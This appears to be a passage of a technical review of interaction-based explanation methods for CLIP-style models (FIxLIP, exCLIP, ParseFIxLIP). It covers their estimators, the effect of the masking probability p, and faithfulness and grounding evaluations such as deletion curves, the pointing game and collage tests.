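At p = 0.7, the formula is nearly right for the full input but is off by 0.027 for the blank one. At p = 0.3, it is the other way round. Baniecki and colleagues prefer higher values of p because an image with most of its patches missing is unrecognisable and unlike anything in the training data, so the model's response to it may be a poor predictor of its response to photographs. They tried 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and report that a formula fitted at 0.7 worked much better on sparser masks than one fitted at 0.3 did on fuller masks.

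As p approaches 1, the masked inputs approach the intact image, and the value for A and the word approaches 0.02. The value for B does the same, so together they approach 0.04, although the score falls by 0.12 when both patches are removed. An elephant that covers thirty patches could therefore get thirty values close to zero. A low p avoids this, but the values then describe how the model treats a few scattered patches on a grey background. The figures 0.076 and 0.044 are both correct averages over different sets of masked inputs, so no further measurement of the model could decide between them.

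Even the sign of a link can depend on p. Marichal and Mathonet give the example of a three-person majority vote, in which any two people win. The interaction between two voters is 1 − 2p, where p is the probability that the third takes part, so it is 0.4 at p = 0.3 and −0.4 at p = 0.7. The two need each other if the third is usually absent, but either one is enough if the third is usually present. Marichal and Mathonet remark that no interaction index suits every practical situation. The Shapley interaction index, a well-known alternative, also involves a choice about p, since it is equivalent to averaging the weighted Banzhaf value over all p from 0 to 1. It gives 0.06 in the game with the two patches. A link that keeps its sign and approximate size at several values of p is safer evidence than one computed at a single value.

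For real inputs, the share of visible parts stays close to p. With 49 patches and 10 tokens at p = 0.7, nearly all masks leave between 30 and 52 of the 59 parts visible, and the chance of drawing the intact input is less than one in a billion. The fitted formula therefore describes pictures and captions with roughly 30% missing, and its value for the complete pair is an extrapolation.

The single terms also need careful interpretation. At p = 0.7, each of the three players in the invented game gets a single term of 0.039, although no player changes the score on its own. Few masks leave only one player visible, so the fit trades accuracy on those masks for accuracy on the rest. The term between the two patches is −0.056, which correctly reflects that they are partly redundant.

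### From pairs back to a heatmap

Baniecki and colleagues prove that the first-order value of part i is

eᵢ + p Σⱼ eᵢⱼ

This is because making part i visible adds eᵢ to the formula, plus eᵢⱼ for every other part j that is already visible, and each other part is visible with probability p. In the invented game at p = 0.7, the word gets 0.039 + 0.7 × (0.044 + 0.044) = 0.101, and each patch gets 0.039 + 0.7 × (0.044 − 0.056) = 0.031. These values equal the average changes in the actual score when each part appears. Marichal and Mathonet prove that they must match, since the best approximation with pair terms has the same first-order values as the game itself. So with an exact fit, FIxLIP gives the same heatmap that a user would get by measuring the average effect of each part directly.

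These averages need not add up to the total change in score. In the example they total 0.162, while the score rises by only 0.12 from the blank input to the full one. Weighted Banzhaf values are therefore not complete in the sense used in Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem, so the theorem does not cover them directly. They measure how much hiding a part changes the score, on average, when a random selection of the other parts is also hidden. They don't show what happens if someone makes the part slightly brighter or replaces it with something else.

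### Scoring every masked image against every masked caption

With 59 players there are 2⁵⁹ masks, so the squared errors have to be summed over a random sample of them. The obvious procedure is to draw m masks of the whole input, hide the chosen patches and tokens in each, and run both encoders m times to get m scores.

This is wasteful for a dual encoder, because the embedding of a masked image doesn't depend on the caption and can be reused with any number of captions. The cross-modal estimator of Baniecki and colleagues draws m masks for the image and, separately, m masks for the caption. It runs each encoder m times and compares every image embedding with every caption embedding, which gives m² scores. With m = 1,000, the encoders process 1,000 images and 1,000 short texts to produce a million scores, each requiring only a dot product.

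This works because, under p-weighting, the probability of a mask is the product of a probability for its image half and one for its text half. Baniecki and colleagues say it is unknown whether the weights behind Shapley interactions can be split this way. They use weighted Banzhaf interactions for this reason and for the control that p offers.

The million scores are not as informative as a million independent ones. If the formula's errors depended almost entirely on which patches are visible, scoring one masked image against 1,000 captions would repeat nearly the same error 1,000 times. Baniecki and colleagues prove that the estimate of the squared error for a given formula remains unbiased, which means that it is right on average. They also bound its variance. Let V be the variance from a single random mask, m_I the number of image masks and m_T the number of text masks. The variance of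 the estimate then lies between

V / (m_I m_T)  and  V (m_I + m_T) / (m_I m_T)

For 1,000 masks of each kind, this is between a millionth and a five-hundredth of V. The million scores are therefore equivalent to about 500 independent scores in the worst case and a million in the best. The theorem concerns the error of a fixed formula and doesn't give a margin of error for an individual map entry. Repeating the estimate with new masks and comparing the maps would give one directly.

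Images have more patches than captions have tokens, so the default settings use more image masks than text masks. For 49 patches, 10 tokens and a budget of 2²¹ scores, these settings give about 7,100 masked images and 300 masked captions.

### The number of pairs

The 196 patches of ViT-B/16 and a 30-token caption give 226 players and 25,425 pairs. Only 5,880 of these pairs contain a patch and a token, while 19,110 contain two patches and 435 contain two tokens.

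Baniecki and colleagues used 2²¹ (about 2.1 million) scores for each weighted Banzhaf explanation. In the largest case, that is roughly 80 scores per unknown term, compared with one score for every two unknowns in the InteractionLIME experiment. The Shapley variant cannot use the cross-modal estimator, so they gave it 2¹⁷ (about 131,000) scores to keep the running time similar. In a timing test on SigLIP 2, the cross-modal estimator made the model's part of the work more than 20 times faster. The whole explanation was only about five times faster, because drawing the masks and solving the least-squares problem then took most of the time. All the experiments together took about 16 days on 16 A100 GPUs.

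exCLIP needs far fewer runs of the model, but it has limits of its own. On ViT-B/16, its published code ran out of memory for captions with more than 24 tokens when Baniecki and colleagues tried it.

They use two shortcuts for large inputs. The first keeps only pairs of one patch and one token. The second computes a first-order attribution, which takes little compute, then picks the 72 parts with the largest absolute values and fits pair terms only for the 2,556 pairs among them. For 196 patches and 30 tokens, their rule selects 62 patches and 10 tokens.

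The results of Marichal and Mathonet suggest that, with independent masks, leaving some pairs out of the formula does not change the best values for the others, provided that the formula includes the single terms and the constant and the program still masks all the parts. The effects of the omitted pairs go into the single terms and the constant, or remain as noise. Choosing which pairs to leave out is riskier, because a patch that supports one word and counts against another has two strong links of opposite sign, which may cancel in its first-order value. The filter could then drop a patch that shows that the model distinguishes two objects.

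Newer estimators are designed to need fewer scores. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) argue that regression on all the interaction terms requires too many scores to be practical. Their method, ProxySHAP, trains an ensemble of decision trees to predict the score from the mask, then computes the trees' interactions exactly. Two parts can interact in a tree only if both are on the same path from root to leaf, so most pairs get a value of zero without further computation. Thies and colleagues show an explanation of SigLIP 2 based on 2,048 model calls and report more accurate CLIP explanations than two earlier estimators, ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ.

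The saving in computation over FIxLIP is smaller than the difference between 2,048 and 2.1 million scores suggests, because FIxLIP gets its 2.1 million scores from about 7,100 images and 300 captions. The trees' predictions may also differ from the model's scores. Thies and colleagues can correct for this by estimating interactions from the trees' errors, but the correction is noisy, and they recommend it mainly for games with fewer than 30 players (here, patches and tokens). Even the CLIP vision transformer with the largest patches divides an image into 49, so a map of a whole image would usually have to rely on the trees alone or use many more scores.

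### Effects that need three parts

A formula with only single and pair terms cannot represent an effect that needs three parts at once. The invented game with two redundant patches contains such an effect, so its pair values depend on p. If the game had only single and pair effects, the interaction between A and the word would be the same whether or not B was visible, and every p would give the same map. A strong dependence on p is therefore a sign that the pair terms are summarising effects that involve three or more parts.

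Baniecki and colleagues found a possible case in a photograph of a clock with writing on it. One patch, which contains the letter T and part of the next letter, has strong links with another patch showing the same written word and with the caption token "town". They suggest that the three parts may act together, as one would expect if the model needs both patches to read the word. The pair terms cannot confirm this, because three separate pair effects could produce the same pattern.

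The gap matters for grounding because phrases often describe combinations. For "a white bird", the map can link "white" and "bird" to the same patch, but it cannot show whether the model responds specifically to a white bird or would respond just as strongly to any white thing and any bird that shared a patch. Distinguishing these requires a term for the two words and the patch together. With 226 players, there are about 1.9 million groups of three, nearly as many as the scores in the entire budget.

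### Words, word fragments and phrases as units

This problem can arise when a token is only a fragment of a word, because the fragment may mean nothing without the rest. When Baniecki and colleagues compared models on pictures of named objects, they left out "goldfish" and "ipod" for the SigLIP models because SigLIP's tokenizer splits each word into several pieces.

In medical captions, leaving such words out would remove much of the content. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (Rymarski, Rempała and colleagues, 2026) studies BiomedCLIP, a CLIP-like model trained on images and texts from the biomedical literature. Its tokenizer can split "saddle embolus", a blood clot lodged where an artery forks, into "sad", "dle", "embol" and "us". If every token is visible with probability 0.5, the complete term appears in one mask out of sixteen. Another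 mask hides all four tokens, and the remaining fourteen leave fragments the model may never have seen in such a context.

Suppose the interaction between a patch and a complete four-fragment term is 0.10, and drops to zero if any fragment is missing. FIxLIP at p = 0.5 then gives the patch a link of 0.10 × 0.5³ = 0.0125 with each fragment. The four links add up to 0.05, half of the actual effect, and each could easily be lost in estimation noise.

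ParseFIxLIP, by Rymarski and colleagues, treats groups of tokens as the players. A mask hides or shows all the tokens in a group together, and the rest of the method is the same as in FIxLIP. In the example, the patch and the whole term would get their full 0.10, because the effect is now between two players instead of among five. Rymarski and colleagues compared four groupings. The first keeps the raw tokens, and the second joins fragments into words. The other two use spaCy, a program that analyses the grammar of sentences. One forms noun phrases, and the other, smart_depth, joins each head word with its modifiers.

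They tested the groupings on radiology images and captions from ROCOv2. On 128 captions of fewer than ten words, noun phrases and smart_depth gave the most accurate formulas. The median rank correlation between predicted and actual scores was close to 0.9, and the median adjusted R² (the share of variation in the scores that the formula explains, minus a penalty for the number of terms) was above 0.7. In a test that adds and removes parts in order of importance, smart_depth scored 0.79 and raw tokens 0.73, but the standard deviations were 0.41 and 0.34, so the two sets of results overlapped a great deal.

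The result was less clear for captions of more than 30 words. With a budget of 50,000 masks, ordinary R² was similar across the groupings, although the differences were statistically significant. Adjusted R² was clearly higher with grouping, and for raw tokens it fell below zero in two cases. Rymarski and colleagues attribute this to the number of terms, since the raw version had more than 70 players and smart_depth condensed the input to fewer than 15 concepts.

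This explanation fits poorly with the number of masks in the budget. Seventy players have about 2,500 single and pair terms. With 50,000 masks, the usual penalty would lower an R² of 0.50 only to 0.47, and the result could be negative only if the ordinary R² was below 0.05. Either the formula explained almost nothing in the two cases, or the calculation used far fewer masks. Comparing the groupings by their fit is also a more general problem, because each grouping defines a different game, and a game with fewer players and no half-words is easier to predict. A better fit therefore doesn't show that the formula better describes how the model treats the original caption.

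The test that adds and removes parts slightly favoured raw tokens over grouped ones on long captions. Rymarski and colleagues explain that the raw map may follow the model's scattered attention to adverbs and background noise, which grouping deliberately leaves out. But if BiomedCLIP does respond to these, a faithful map should show it. A grouped map may be easier for a radiologist to read because it hides some of the model's odd behaviour.

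In one example from Rymarski and colleagues, the caption is "CT angiogram with saddle embolus". The raw map gives much of its weight to "angiogram", the type of scan, while the smart_depth map concentrates on the clot, which they count as an improvement. The grouped map measures the effect of the whole term more directly, but it can't show whether "embolus" accounts for all of that effect and "saddle" for none. Similarly, when "the right kidney" is treated as a single unit, the phrase links with the correct kidney, but the map has no separate value for "right".

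To investigate this, they swapped "left" and "right" in the caption of a breast image. The maps suggested that BiomedCLIP does distinguish the two, probably by position in the picture. The parser had put "breast" and "nodule" into different groups, so the test could not show which side the model would link to the two words together. In the same image, the arrow pointing to the nodule had more influence than the nodule itself. Turning another scan upside down lowered its score from 0.459 to 0.306, and the strongest links moved from the anatomy to the printed numbers. These are individual cases with no independent record of what the model relied on, but they are reasons to test whether BiomedCLIP uses arrows and numbers, for example by erasing them from many scans and comparing the scores.

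## Tests that remove patches and words

A faithful interaction map should predict how the CLIP score changes when parts of the input are removed. Researchers can test this without human object annotations by removing patches or words in the order the map ranks them and recording the score after each step. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) credits Petsiuk and colleagues with the two standard curves. A deletion curve starts with the intact input and removes the highest-ranked parts first, so a good ranking makes the score fall early and leaves a small area under the curve. An insertion curve starts with an empty or blurred input and adds the highest-ranked parts first, so a good ranking produces a large area.

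### One input held fixed

Moeller and colleagues ran both tests on each side of the pair, changing the image while the caption stayed intact and then the reverse. The pairs came from COCO, Microsoft's collection of captioned everyday scenes. The areas for OpenAI's ViT-B/16 model were:

| Ranking method | Image deletion (lower is better) | Image insertion (higher is better) | Text deletion (lower is better) | Text insertion (higher is better) |
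|---|---|---|---|---|
| exCLIP | 16.33 | 24.43 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| InteractionLIME | 20.25 | 20.58 | 1.07 | 1.04 |
| Interaction-CAM | 21.04 | 20.47 | 1.35 | 0.95 |
| ITSM, final vectors | 23.97 | 16.24 | 1.15 | 0.99 |
| ITSM, second-last layer | 20.91 | 20.60 | 1.30 | 0.92 |
| Random order | 20.47 | 20.47 | 1.31 | 0.96 |

On the image side, exCLIP's deletion area is 20% below that of a random order, and its insertion area is 19% above. Interaction-CAM does no better than a random order. On the text side, exCLIP and InteractionLIME score almost the same. Moeller and colleagues repeated the tests on a model trained on LAION, a public collection of web images and captions, and fine-tuned on COCO. On this model, InteractionLIME ranked words slightly better than exCLIP, with areas of 4.05 against 4.32 for deletion and 9.89 against 9.26 for insertion. exCLIP still did much better on images, with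 a deletion area of 65.94 against 85.04 for a random order.

ITSM on the final vectors ranks patches worse than chance, as one would expect if its maps are inverted, as Li and colleagues described. Its scores with the ranking reversed can be calculated from the table. Removing patches from the lowest-ranked upwards produces the same images as adding them from the highest-ranked downwards, in the opposite order. The reversed ranking's deletion area is therefore the original ranking's insertion area, and vice versa, provided that both tests fill the gaps in the same way, as the equal areas for a random order suggest. Reversed, ITSM would score 16.24 for deletion and 23.97 for insertion, almost the same as exCLIP. On the fine-tuned LAION model it would score 69.01 and 101.35, behind exCLIP's 65.94 and 113.35 but well ahead of everything else.

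Moeller and colleagues did not test the reversed map, and the comparison doesn't make ITSM a sound method. Its text rankings are not inverted, so a user would have to know which side to reverse, and nothing in CLIP's training determines that. But on OpenAI's model, most of exCLIP's advantage over ITSM, which needs far less computation, comes from getting the sign right.

The four tests also don't check whether exCLIP links particular words to the right regions. To rank patches against an intact caption, a method needs one number per patch, presumably the patch's total over all the caption's tokens. The two invented elephant-and-bird maps have identical totals, so they would get the same result in all four tests, although one of them links the words mostly to the wrong animals. The results are still good evidence that exCLIP's totals make a faithful heatmap.

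### Both inputs masked together

Baniecki and colleagues designed a test that does depend on the pair entries. It treats an explanation as a formula that predicts the score of any mixture of visible patches and words, by adding up the terms for the visible parts and pairs. For each number k of visible parts, a search program looks for the set M_max,k with the highest predicted score and the set M_min,k with the lowest. CLIP then scores both sets, and the test adds up the differences:

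AID = Σₖ [ν(M_max,k) − ν(M_min,k)]

Here ν is the model's actual score, and AID is the area between the insertion and deletion curves. A random ranking has an AID of about 0. There are too many sets to try them all, so the program builds each one greedily, adding at each step the part that changes the prediction most.

With a first-order explanation, the best set of five parts is the best set of four plus the next best part, so each set contains the smaller ones. With pair terms, a larger set can leave out parts that were in a smaller one. In one photograph, the best small set contained the word "child" and patches of the child's face, but a larger one contained patches of the man and the pizza, with their words, and left out the child.

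Baniecki and colleagues rescale the curves so that the intact image-caption pair scores 100% and the fully masked pair scores 0%, but partly masked pairs can fall outside this range. Hiding redundant parts sometimes raised the score above 100%. In one photograph, hiding the smiling faces while leaving words such as "man", "child" and "smiling" visible lowered the score below 0%.

The search concentrates on extreme sets, so Baniecki and colleagues also test ordinary ones. They draw 1,000 random masks per input, keeping each part visible with probability p, and measure the correlation between the predicted and actual scores, which they call the p-faithfulness correlation. They use Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the scores, because methods such as Grad-ECLIP do not produce values on the scale of the CLIP score.

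Both tests used 1,000 COCO pairs. FIxLIP recovered the joint ranking of patches and words well, but exCLIP did not. FIxLIP also found parts whose removal raises the score, which the gradient-based methods missed. The alternative methods, including exCLIP, reached rank correlations of only about 0.5. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, an explanation with a correlation of 0.5 correctly ranks two random masks about two-thirds of the time, compared with half the time for guessing.

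The tests used the 1,000 pairs that CLIP scored highest, so they provide little evidence about poor matches, which users may be more interested in having explained. The comparison with exCLIP in these two tests also covers only ViT-B/32, because exCLIP ran out of memory on longer captions with the larger model. Moeller and colleagues had run their deletion tests on ViT-B/16, so the two groups never ran their masking tests of exCLIP on the same network.

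### Why exCLIP passes one test and fails the other

Baniecki and colleagues think exCLIP fails because it estimates only the links between patches and words. It has no terms for individual patches or words, for pairs of patches, or for pairs of words.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Its three parts are the words "photo" and "dog" and one patch that shows a dog. When both inputs are blank, the score is 0.15. The word "photo" adds 0.06 whatever the image shows, and "dog" adds 0.05 only when the patch is visible, so the intact pair scores 0.26. exCLIP's calculation, done exactly, would correctly give the patch a link of 0.05 with "dog" and none with "photo".

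Among the sets of two parts, exCLIP predicts the highest score for "dog" with its patch and the lowest for "photo" with either of the other parts. The actual scores are 0.20 and 0.21, so exCLIP gets 0.20 − 0.21 = −0.01 at this size, even though it has every link right. A formula with a term for "photo" would order the sets correctly.

The conditional tests also have this problem, since removing "photo" from the caption of an intact image also lowers the score by 0.06. InteractionLIME has no single terms either, but its fit spreads such effects over the word's links with all the patches, so the word's total includes them. This may be one reason it ranks words at least as well as exCLIP.

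A fairer test of exCLIP would remove the effects of the image alone and the caption alone from the scores before comparing. For any masked image and masked caption, one can compute the same contrast of four scores that exCLIP divides up for the intact pair. This cancels those effects, and the remainder can be compared with the sum of the visible patch-word entries in either method's map. The extra scores take almost no compute in a dual encoder. Neither group reports this comparison. It might favor exCLIP, which did better than FIxLIP in the test with four combined ImageNet pictures whenever the caption named two or more objects. That test also uses only patch-word entries.

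FIxLIP also has an advantage that would remain after such a correction. Its terms are fitted by regression to best predict the scores of randomly masked inputs, and the tests measure how well it predicts such scores, with the same grey patches and hidden tokens. The correlation test uses newly drawn masks, so FIxLIP can't do well by memorising, and its result does show that single and pair terms capture much of CLIP's behaviour under masking. exCLIP doesn't use partly masked inputs, so it isn't fitted to grey squares. It is useful to know that FIxLIP predicts masked scores better than exCLIP, but this doesn't settle which map better describes how CLIP scores the intact pair.

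The same issue arises beyond CLIP. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) ranks the features of an image by directly optimising the areas under the insertion and deletion curves, and evaluates rankings by the difference between those areas. Such a method should score well on that measure almost by construction.

### Masked inputs and natural ones

All these tests give the model inputs that were rare or absent in its training data. When grey squares cover parts of a photograph, the score may fall because information is missing or because the image is unusual. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes this problem for image classifiers. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) raises it for language models, where removing a word may test how well the model handles sentences with missing words more than how much the word mattered.

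The filling can also carry meaning. If a caption mentions fog, grey squares might raise the score, and a black reference image might do the same for a caption about a night sky. *Back to the Baseline* recounts an earlier experiment in which the ranking of six attribution methods changed with the filling. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, found that rankings by insertion and by deletion often disagree. It also describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately absurd explanation that can outscore serious methods on existing faithfulness metrics. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) reports that even black images with no content can produce high confidence, so a high score at some point on a curve doesn't necessarily mean that the visible parts contain good evidence.

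Baniecki and colleagues answer the objection by setting a high p, which gives most weight to inputs that are still largely visible. Their best evidence is that the formulas fitted at p = 0.7 also worked well on sparser masks.

This reduces the problem but does not remove it, because few pictures on the web have nearly a third of their area covered by grey squares. The area between the curves also covers every stage from the intact input to the blank one, whatever p the method used, so it mixes more natural inputs with less natural ones. As expected, FIxLIP at 0.7 did better while less than half of the input was missing, and FIxLIP at 0.3 did better after that.

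The choice of p also doesn't change what replaces the removed patches and words. Baniecki and colleagues mention other ways to hide a word, such as deleting it or replacing it with a marker for an unknown word, but their curves use only one. Repeating the tests with a blurred or average-coloured filling would show whether the ranking of the methods depends on the use of grey squares. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* uses two kinds of filling for this reason.

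Another response to the criticism of deletion tests is to replace parts instead of hiding them. Moeller and colleagues acknowledge this criticism and add an experiment that swaps one object name in the caption for another. The altered caption is still an ordinary sentence, so a change in the score is easier to interpret. Replacement works well for words, but image patches have no equally simple substitute.

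### Random weights and outside replications

Adebayo and colleagues introduced the parameter-randomisation test, which changes the model and leaves the input alone. The researcher replaces some or all of the trained weights with random numbers and computes the map again. If the map hardly changes, it can't be describing what the model learned. Some methods fail this test. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three feed-forward layers of VGG16, an image classifier, and found that the maps from a method called SplitLRP kept almost exactly the same ranking of pixels, with a Spearman correlation of about 1.00. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because a method can pass and still be uninformative, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out.

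Neither Moeller and colleagues nor Baniecki and colleagues report testing their method on a model with random weights. FIxLIP needs this check less because it uses only the model's scores, so random weights that change the scores also change the map. The result for exCLIP is harder to predict. The entries in its map must add up to the new model's D, the contrast of four scores that the map divides up, but their pattern could partly survive. Each entry contains the difference between the real image's vector and the black image's vector at the second-to-last layer. If only the layers after that point are random, these differences come from trained layers and may still follow the outlines of objects.

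The most informative randomisation test for CLIP would probably randomise the text encoder and leave the image encoder unchanged. The links between words and their objects should then disappear. If the heatmap for "dog" still outlined the dog, the outline would have come from the image encoder alone. The test requires computing each heatmap a second time, but it doesn't require marking objects in the images.

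No independent group appears to have repeated the main tests of either method. For exCLIP, the comparison by Baniecki and colleagues comes closest. They ran the published code themselves but did not repeat the four conditional tests. For FIxLIP, Rymarski and colleagues used the same kinds of test on BiomedCLIP with radiology images, but they compared ways of grouping tokens, not FIxLIP with exCLIP. One of them, Biecek, also co-wrote the FIxLIP paper.

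*Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó, 2026) applied exCLIP's code to 18 pictures from a classic study of eye movements. People who hear "the boy will eat" tend to look at the cake before anyone mentions it, whereas "the boy will move" leaves several objects possible. The maps of four CLIP models showed the same preference. Before the object was named, a verb like "eat" raised the target's lead over the other objects by 0.23 to 0.32, on a scale where a map's positive values add up to 1.

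Padó is also an author of exCLIP, so this is not an independent test. Agreement with human gaze shows that a map is plausible but does not establish that it is faithful. Shankar and colleagues set all negative values to zero because researchers generally consider them unreliable, and this gave better results than the alternatives that kept them. This is a reason to be cautious about negative exCLIP entries, which Moeller and colleagues interpret as CLIP penalising mismatches between words and objects.

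### A shop sign in a deletion test

If a method passed all of these tests, including those with natural-looking fillings and random weights, its maps would be faithful. But the model might still be matching the caption by some means other than recognising the things named in the caption.

In an invented example, a photograph of a shop window shows loaves of bread and a sign that reads "BREAD", and the caption is "fresh bread for sale". The intact image scores 0.30. Hiding the sign lowers the score to 0.20, hiding the loaves lowers it only to 0.28, and hiding both lowers it to 0.18. A map that ranks the sign first gives a deletion curve of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.18, with an area of 0.44. A map that ranks the loaves first gives 0.30, 0.28 and 0.18, with an area of 0.52. The lower area is better, and the first map is correctly rated higher because this model relies mainly on the writing.

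A second model might recognise the loaves and nearly ignore the sign, with the sizes of the two effects swapped. The best map for that model ranks the loaves first and also has an area of 0.44. Deletion areas would therefore be the same for a model that reads the sign and a model that recognises bread. The joint tests have the same limitation. If the sign's patch and the caption word "bread" raise the score together, a strong link between them predicts the masked scores correctly and improves both the area between the curves and the rank correlation. The link between "doll" and the printed word "dollar" in one of FIxLIP's maps could be entirely faithful in this sense.

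Cues without writing pass the deletion test just as easily. If CLIP links "eat" to a cake because the two often occur together in web captions, hiding the cake will lower the score, and the test will count the link as correct. Shankar and colleagues suggest that such correlations in the training data could explain their result.

Inspecting the patch that a map ranks first can reveal that the patch contains a sign. But when writing and an object share a patch, as on a labelled bottle, hiding the patch removes both. Separating them requires a finer edit, such as inpainting, which erases only the letters and fills the gap with plausible background.

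## Comparison with objects marked by people

Some image collections include boxes that people drew around the objects. If a caption mentions a dog and the map for "dog" is strongest inside the dog's box, the map matches where a person marked the dog. Unlike the deletion tests, this comparison uses the links of individual words, so it can distinguish the two invented elephant-and-bird maps. All the positive values for "elephant" fall on the elephant in the first map, but only 6 out of 17 do in the second.

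### Accuracy, energy and the size of the box

Zhang and colleagues introduced the pointing game in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) to test how well a map finds a named kind of object in a crowded scene. The tester takes the highest point of the map and counts a hit if it lies on an object of that kind, and a miss if it doesn't. Pointing-game accuracy (PGA) is the share of hits. It depends only on the peak, so a map with one well-placed peak and a lot of scattered weight gets full marks. *Score-CAM* (2019) proposed a version that takes account of the whole map. Pointing-game energy (PGE), in the form used for exCLIP, is

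PGE = positive values inside the box / positive values in the whole image

Neither measure means much without the size of the box. ViT-B/16 cuts an image into 14 × 14 patches. A map that gives all 196 patches the same positive value has an energy equal to the share of the image that the box covers, and a randomly chosen patch has the same chance of being a hit. An energy of 0.60 can therefore be poor or excellent:

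| Box, in patches | Chance level | Energy of 0.60 compared with chance |
|---|---|---|
| 12 × 12 | 73% | 0.8 times |
| 7 × 7 | 25% | 2.4 times |
| 2 × 2 | 2% | 29 times |

Photographers also tend to put their subject in the middle, so a method that always points at the centre may do better than the box size suggests. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* includes such a method as a baseline. *There and Back Again* (2020) gives separate results for harder images, where the named objects cover less than a quarter of the picture and at least one other kind of object is present.

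A box is also only a rough outline of an object. The box around a surfboard held diagonally contains mostly sea, and a map that highlighted only the sea inside the box would have an energy of 1. *Score-CAM* notes that exact outlines would make the measure more accurate. COCO has such outlines, and the original pointing game used them, but the exCLIP results below use boxes.

### exCLIP on three datasets

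Moeller and colleagues selected objects that were the only one of their class in the image, that the caption mentioned, and whose box was larger than one patch. For COCO, they matched class names to caption words with a dictionary of synonyms and obtained 3,500 image-caption pairs. Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs in which annotators had already linked phrases to boxes, supplied 8,000. Another 500 came from Hard Negative Captions (HNC), for which a program writes short captions in the form subject, predicate, object. For each pair, they compared the box with the map for the tokens that name the object. The results for OpenAI's unmodified ViT-B/16, in percent, were:

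| Method | COCO, median energy | COCO, accuracy | Flickr30k, median energy | Flickr30k, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exCLIP | 72.3 | 79.0 | 64.4 | 72.1 |
| Interaction-CAM | 38.6 | 54.6 | 33.5 | 51.4 |
| ITSM, second-last layer | 29.8 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 37.4 |
| InteractionLIME | 27.9 | 34.9 | 25.8 | 33.1 |
| ITSM, final vectors | 18.1 | 21.4 | 19.5 | 23.3 |

On HNC, exCLIP had a median energy of 57.0 and an accuracy of 65.0. In the published results, Interaction-CAM has the same two Flickr30k values for two differently trained models, so one pair is probably a copying error.

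Moeller and colleagues do not report what a random map would score, but the results for InteractionLIME suggest about 28% on COCO. In the deletion tests, InteractionLIME ranked image patches hardly better than chance. Across the four models they tried, its median energy lies between 27.9 and 28.8 on COCO and between 25.7 and 25.8 on Flickr30k. The values would vary this little if they depended on the size of the boxes and not on the model. A chance level near 28% also seems plausible for COCO because objects that appear once and are mentioned in the caption are often large. If this is right, exCLIP's 72.3 is about two and a half times chance.

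ITSM on the final vectors scores below that level, which fits the earlier finding that its maps are inverted. Reversing them would presumably raise the score, so some of exCLIP's lead here may also come from having the correct sign. The published energies aren't enough to repeat the calculation made for the deletion tests.

### One object's name and another object's box

Captions tend to mention conspicuous objects, so a map that highlighted the most conspicuous object for every word would do well in this test. This can be ruled out only if the same image produces different maps for different words. Moeller and colleagues took COCO images with at least two classes of object that each appeared exactly once, and added up the attribution between each object's name and each object's box. The total was positive for 97.1% of pairings of a name with its own box and negative for 65.6% of pairings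 with a different object's box.

The first figure alone would be weak evidence, because if nearly all the entries in exCLIP's maps were positive, nearly all the totals would be too, whether or not the model could tell the objects apart. The second figure rules out both this explanation and the possibility that the map is the same for every word. Together, the two figures are better evidence of word-object links than the energy scores.

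Moeller and colleagues conclude that CLIP penalises mismatches, but this conclusion depends on the reference image, which sets the zero point. With a grey reference image instead of a black one, a slightly negative total could become slightly positive. Comparing the two boxes' totals for the same word would probably depend less on the reference, but they don't report how often the right box had the higher total. Their experiment with altered captions tests the idea of a penalty more directly.

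In the remaining third of cases, the other object's box did not have a negative total. Moeller and colleagues often found positive totals in scenes of tennis courts, streets, bathrooms and kitchens, which suggests that CLIP has trouble separating things that usually appear together. Overlapping boxes may explain some of these cases. The box around a horse usually includes part of its rider, so "rider" would get a positive total there even from a model that distinguishes the two perfectly.

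### Four pictures in one image

The collage test of Baniecki and colleagues avoids overlapping boxes and differences in object size. They chose ten ImageNet classes, including husky, church, tractor and pizza, and formed ten combinations of four classes. For each combination they made 50 collages, with captions that name one to four of the objects.

Their score, pointing game recognition, counts an entry as correct if it is positive and links a word to its own picture, or if it is negative and links a word to one of the other pictures. The score is the sum of the absolute values of the correct entries divided by the same sum for all entries between words and patches. Suppose the entries for "cat" add up to 6 on the cat, −1 on the tractor, −2 on the ball and 1 on the banana, and the entries within each picture have the same sign. The correct entries then contribute 9 of the total of 10, so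 the score is 0.9.

By this formula, the random baseline of 0.25 that Baniecki and colleagues give is correct only if the random values are all positive. Values with random signs would score 0.5 on average. A map with the same negative value everywhere would score 0.75, because three of the four pictures are wrong for any word. The score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many of a method's values are negative.

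For first-order methods, the result follows almost entirely from arithmetic. Suppose that a method has one heatmap for all the words, without negative values, and that the caption names n objects. Weight on the cat's picture is then correct for "cat" and wrong for the other n − 1 words. At most one nth of the weight can be correct, however good the heatmap is. The scores on ViT-B/32 were:

| | One object named | Two | Three | Four |
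|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit for one positive heatmap | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| FIxLIP, p = 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| exCLIP | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Grad-ECLIP stays close to the limit when there are two or more objects. Its last value is slightly above the limit, so its maps can't have met these assumptions exactly.

exCLIP leads as soon as the caption names two objects, although it did badly when Baniecki and colleagues masked images and captions together. The collage score uses only the links between patches and words, so the terms that exCLIP lacks don't count against it here. On ViT-B/16, exCLIP's lead with four objects was a little smaller, at 0.87 against 0.81 for the best version of FIxLIP. That version used p = 0.5, while p = 0.7, the best of the three settings on the smaller model, scored 0.78.

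A high score here is good evidence that a model doesn't confuse the named things with each other. It is weaker evidence that the model recognises the things themselves, because everything in a word's own picture counts as correct. Without lowering its score, a model could identify a husky by the snow, a plane by the sky, or an iPod by its name if the picture shows it.

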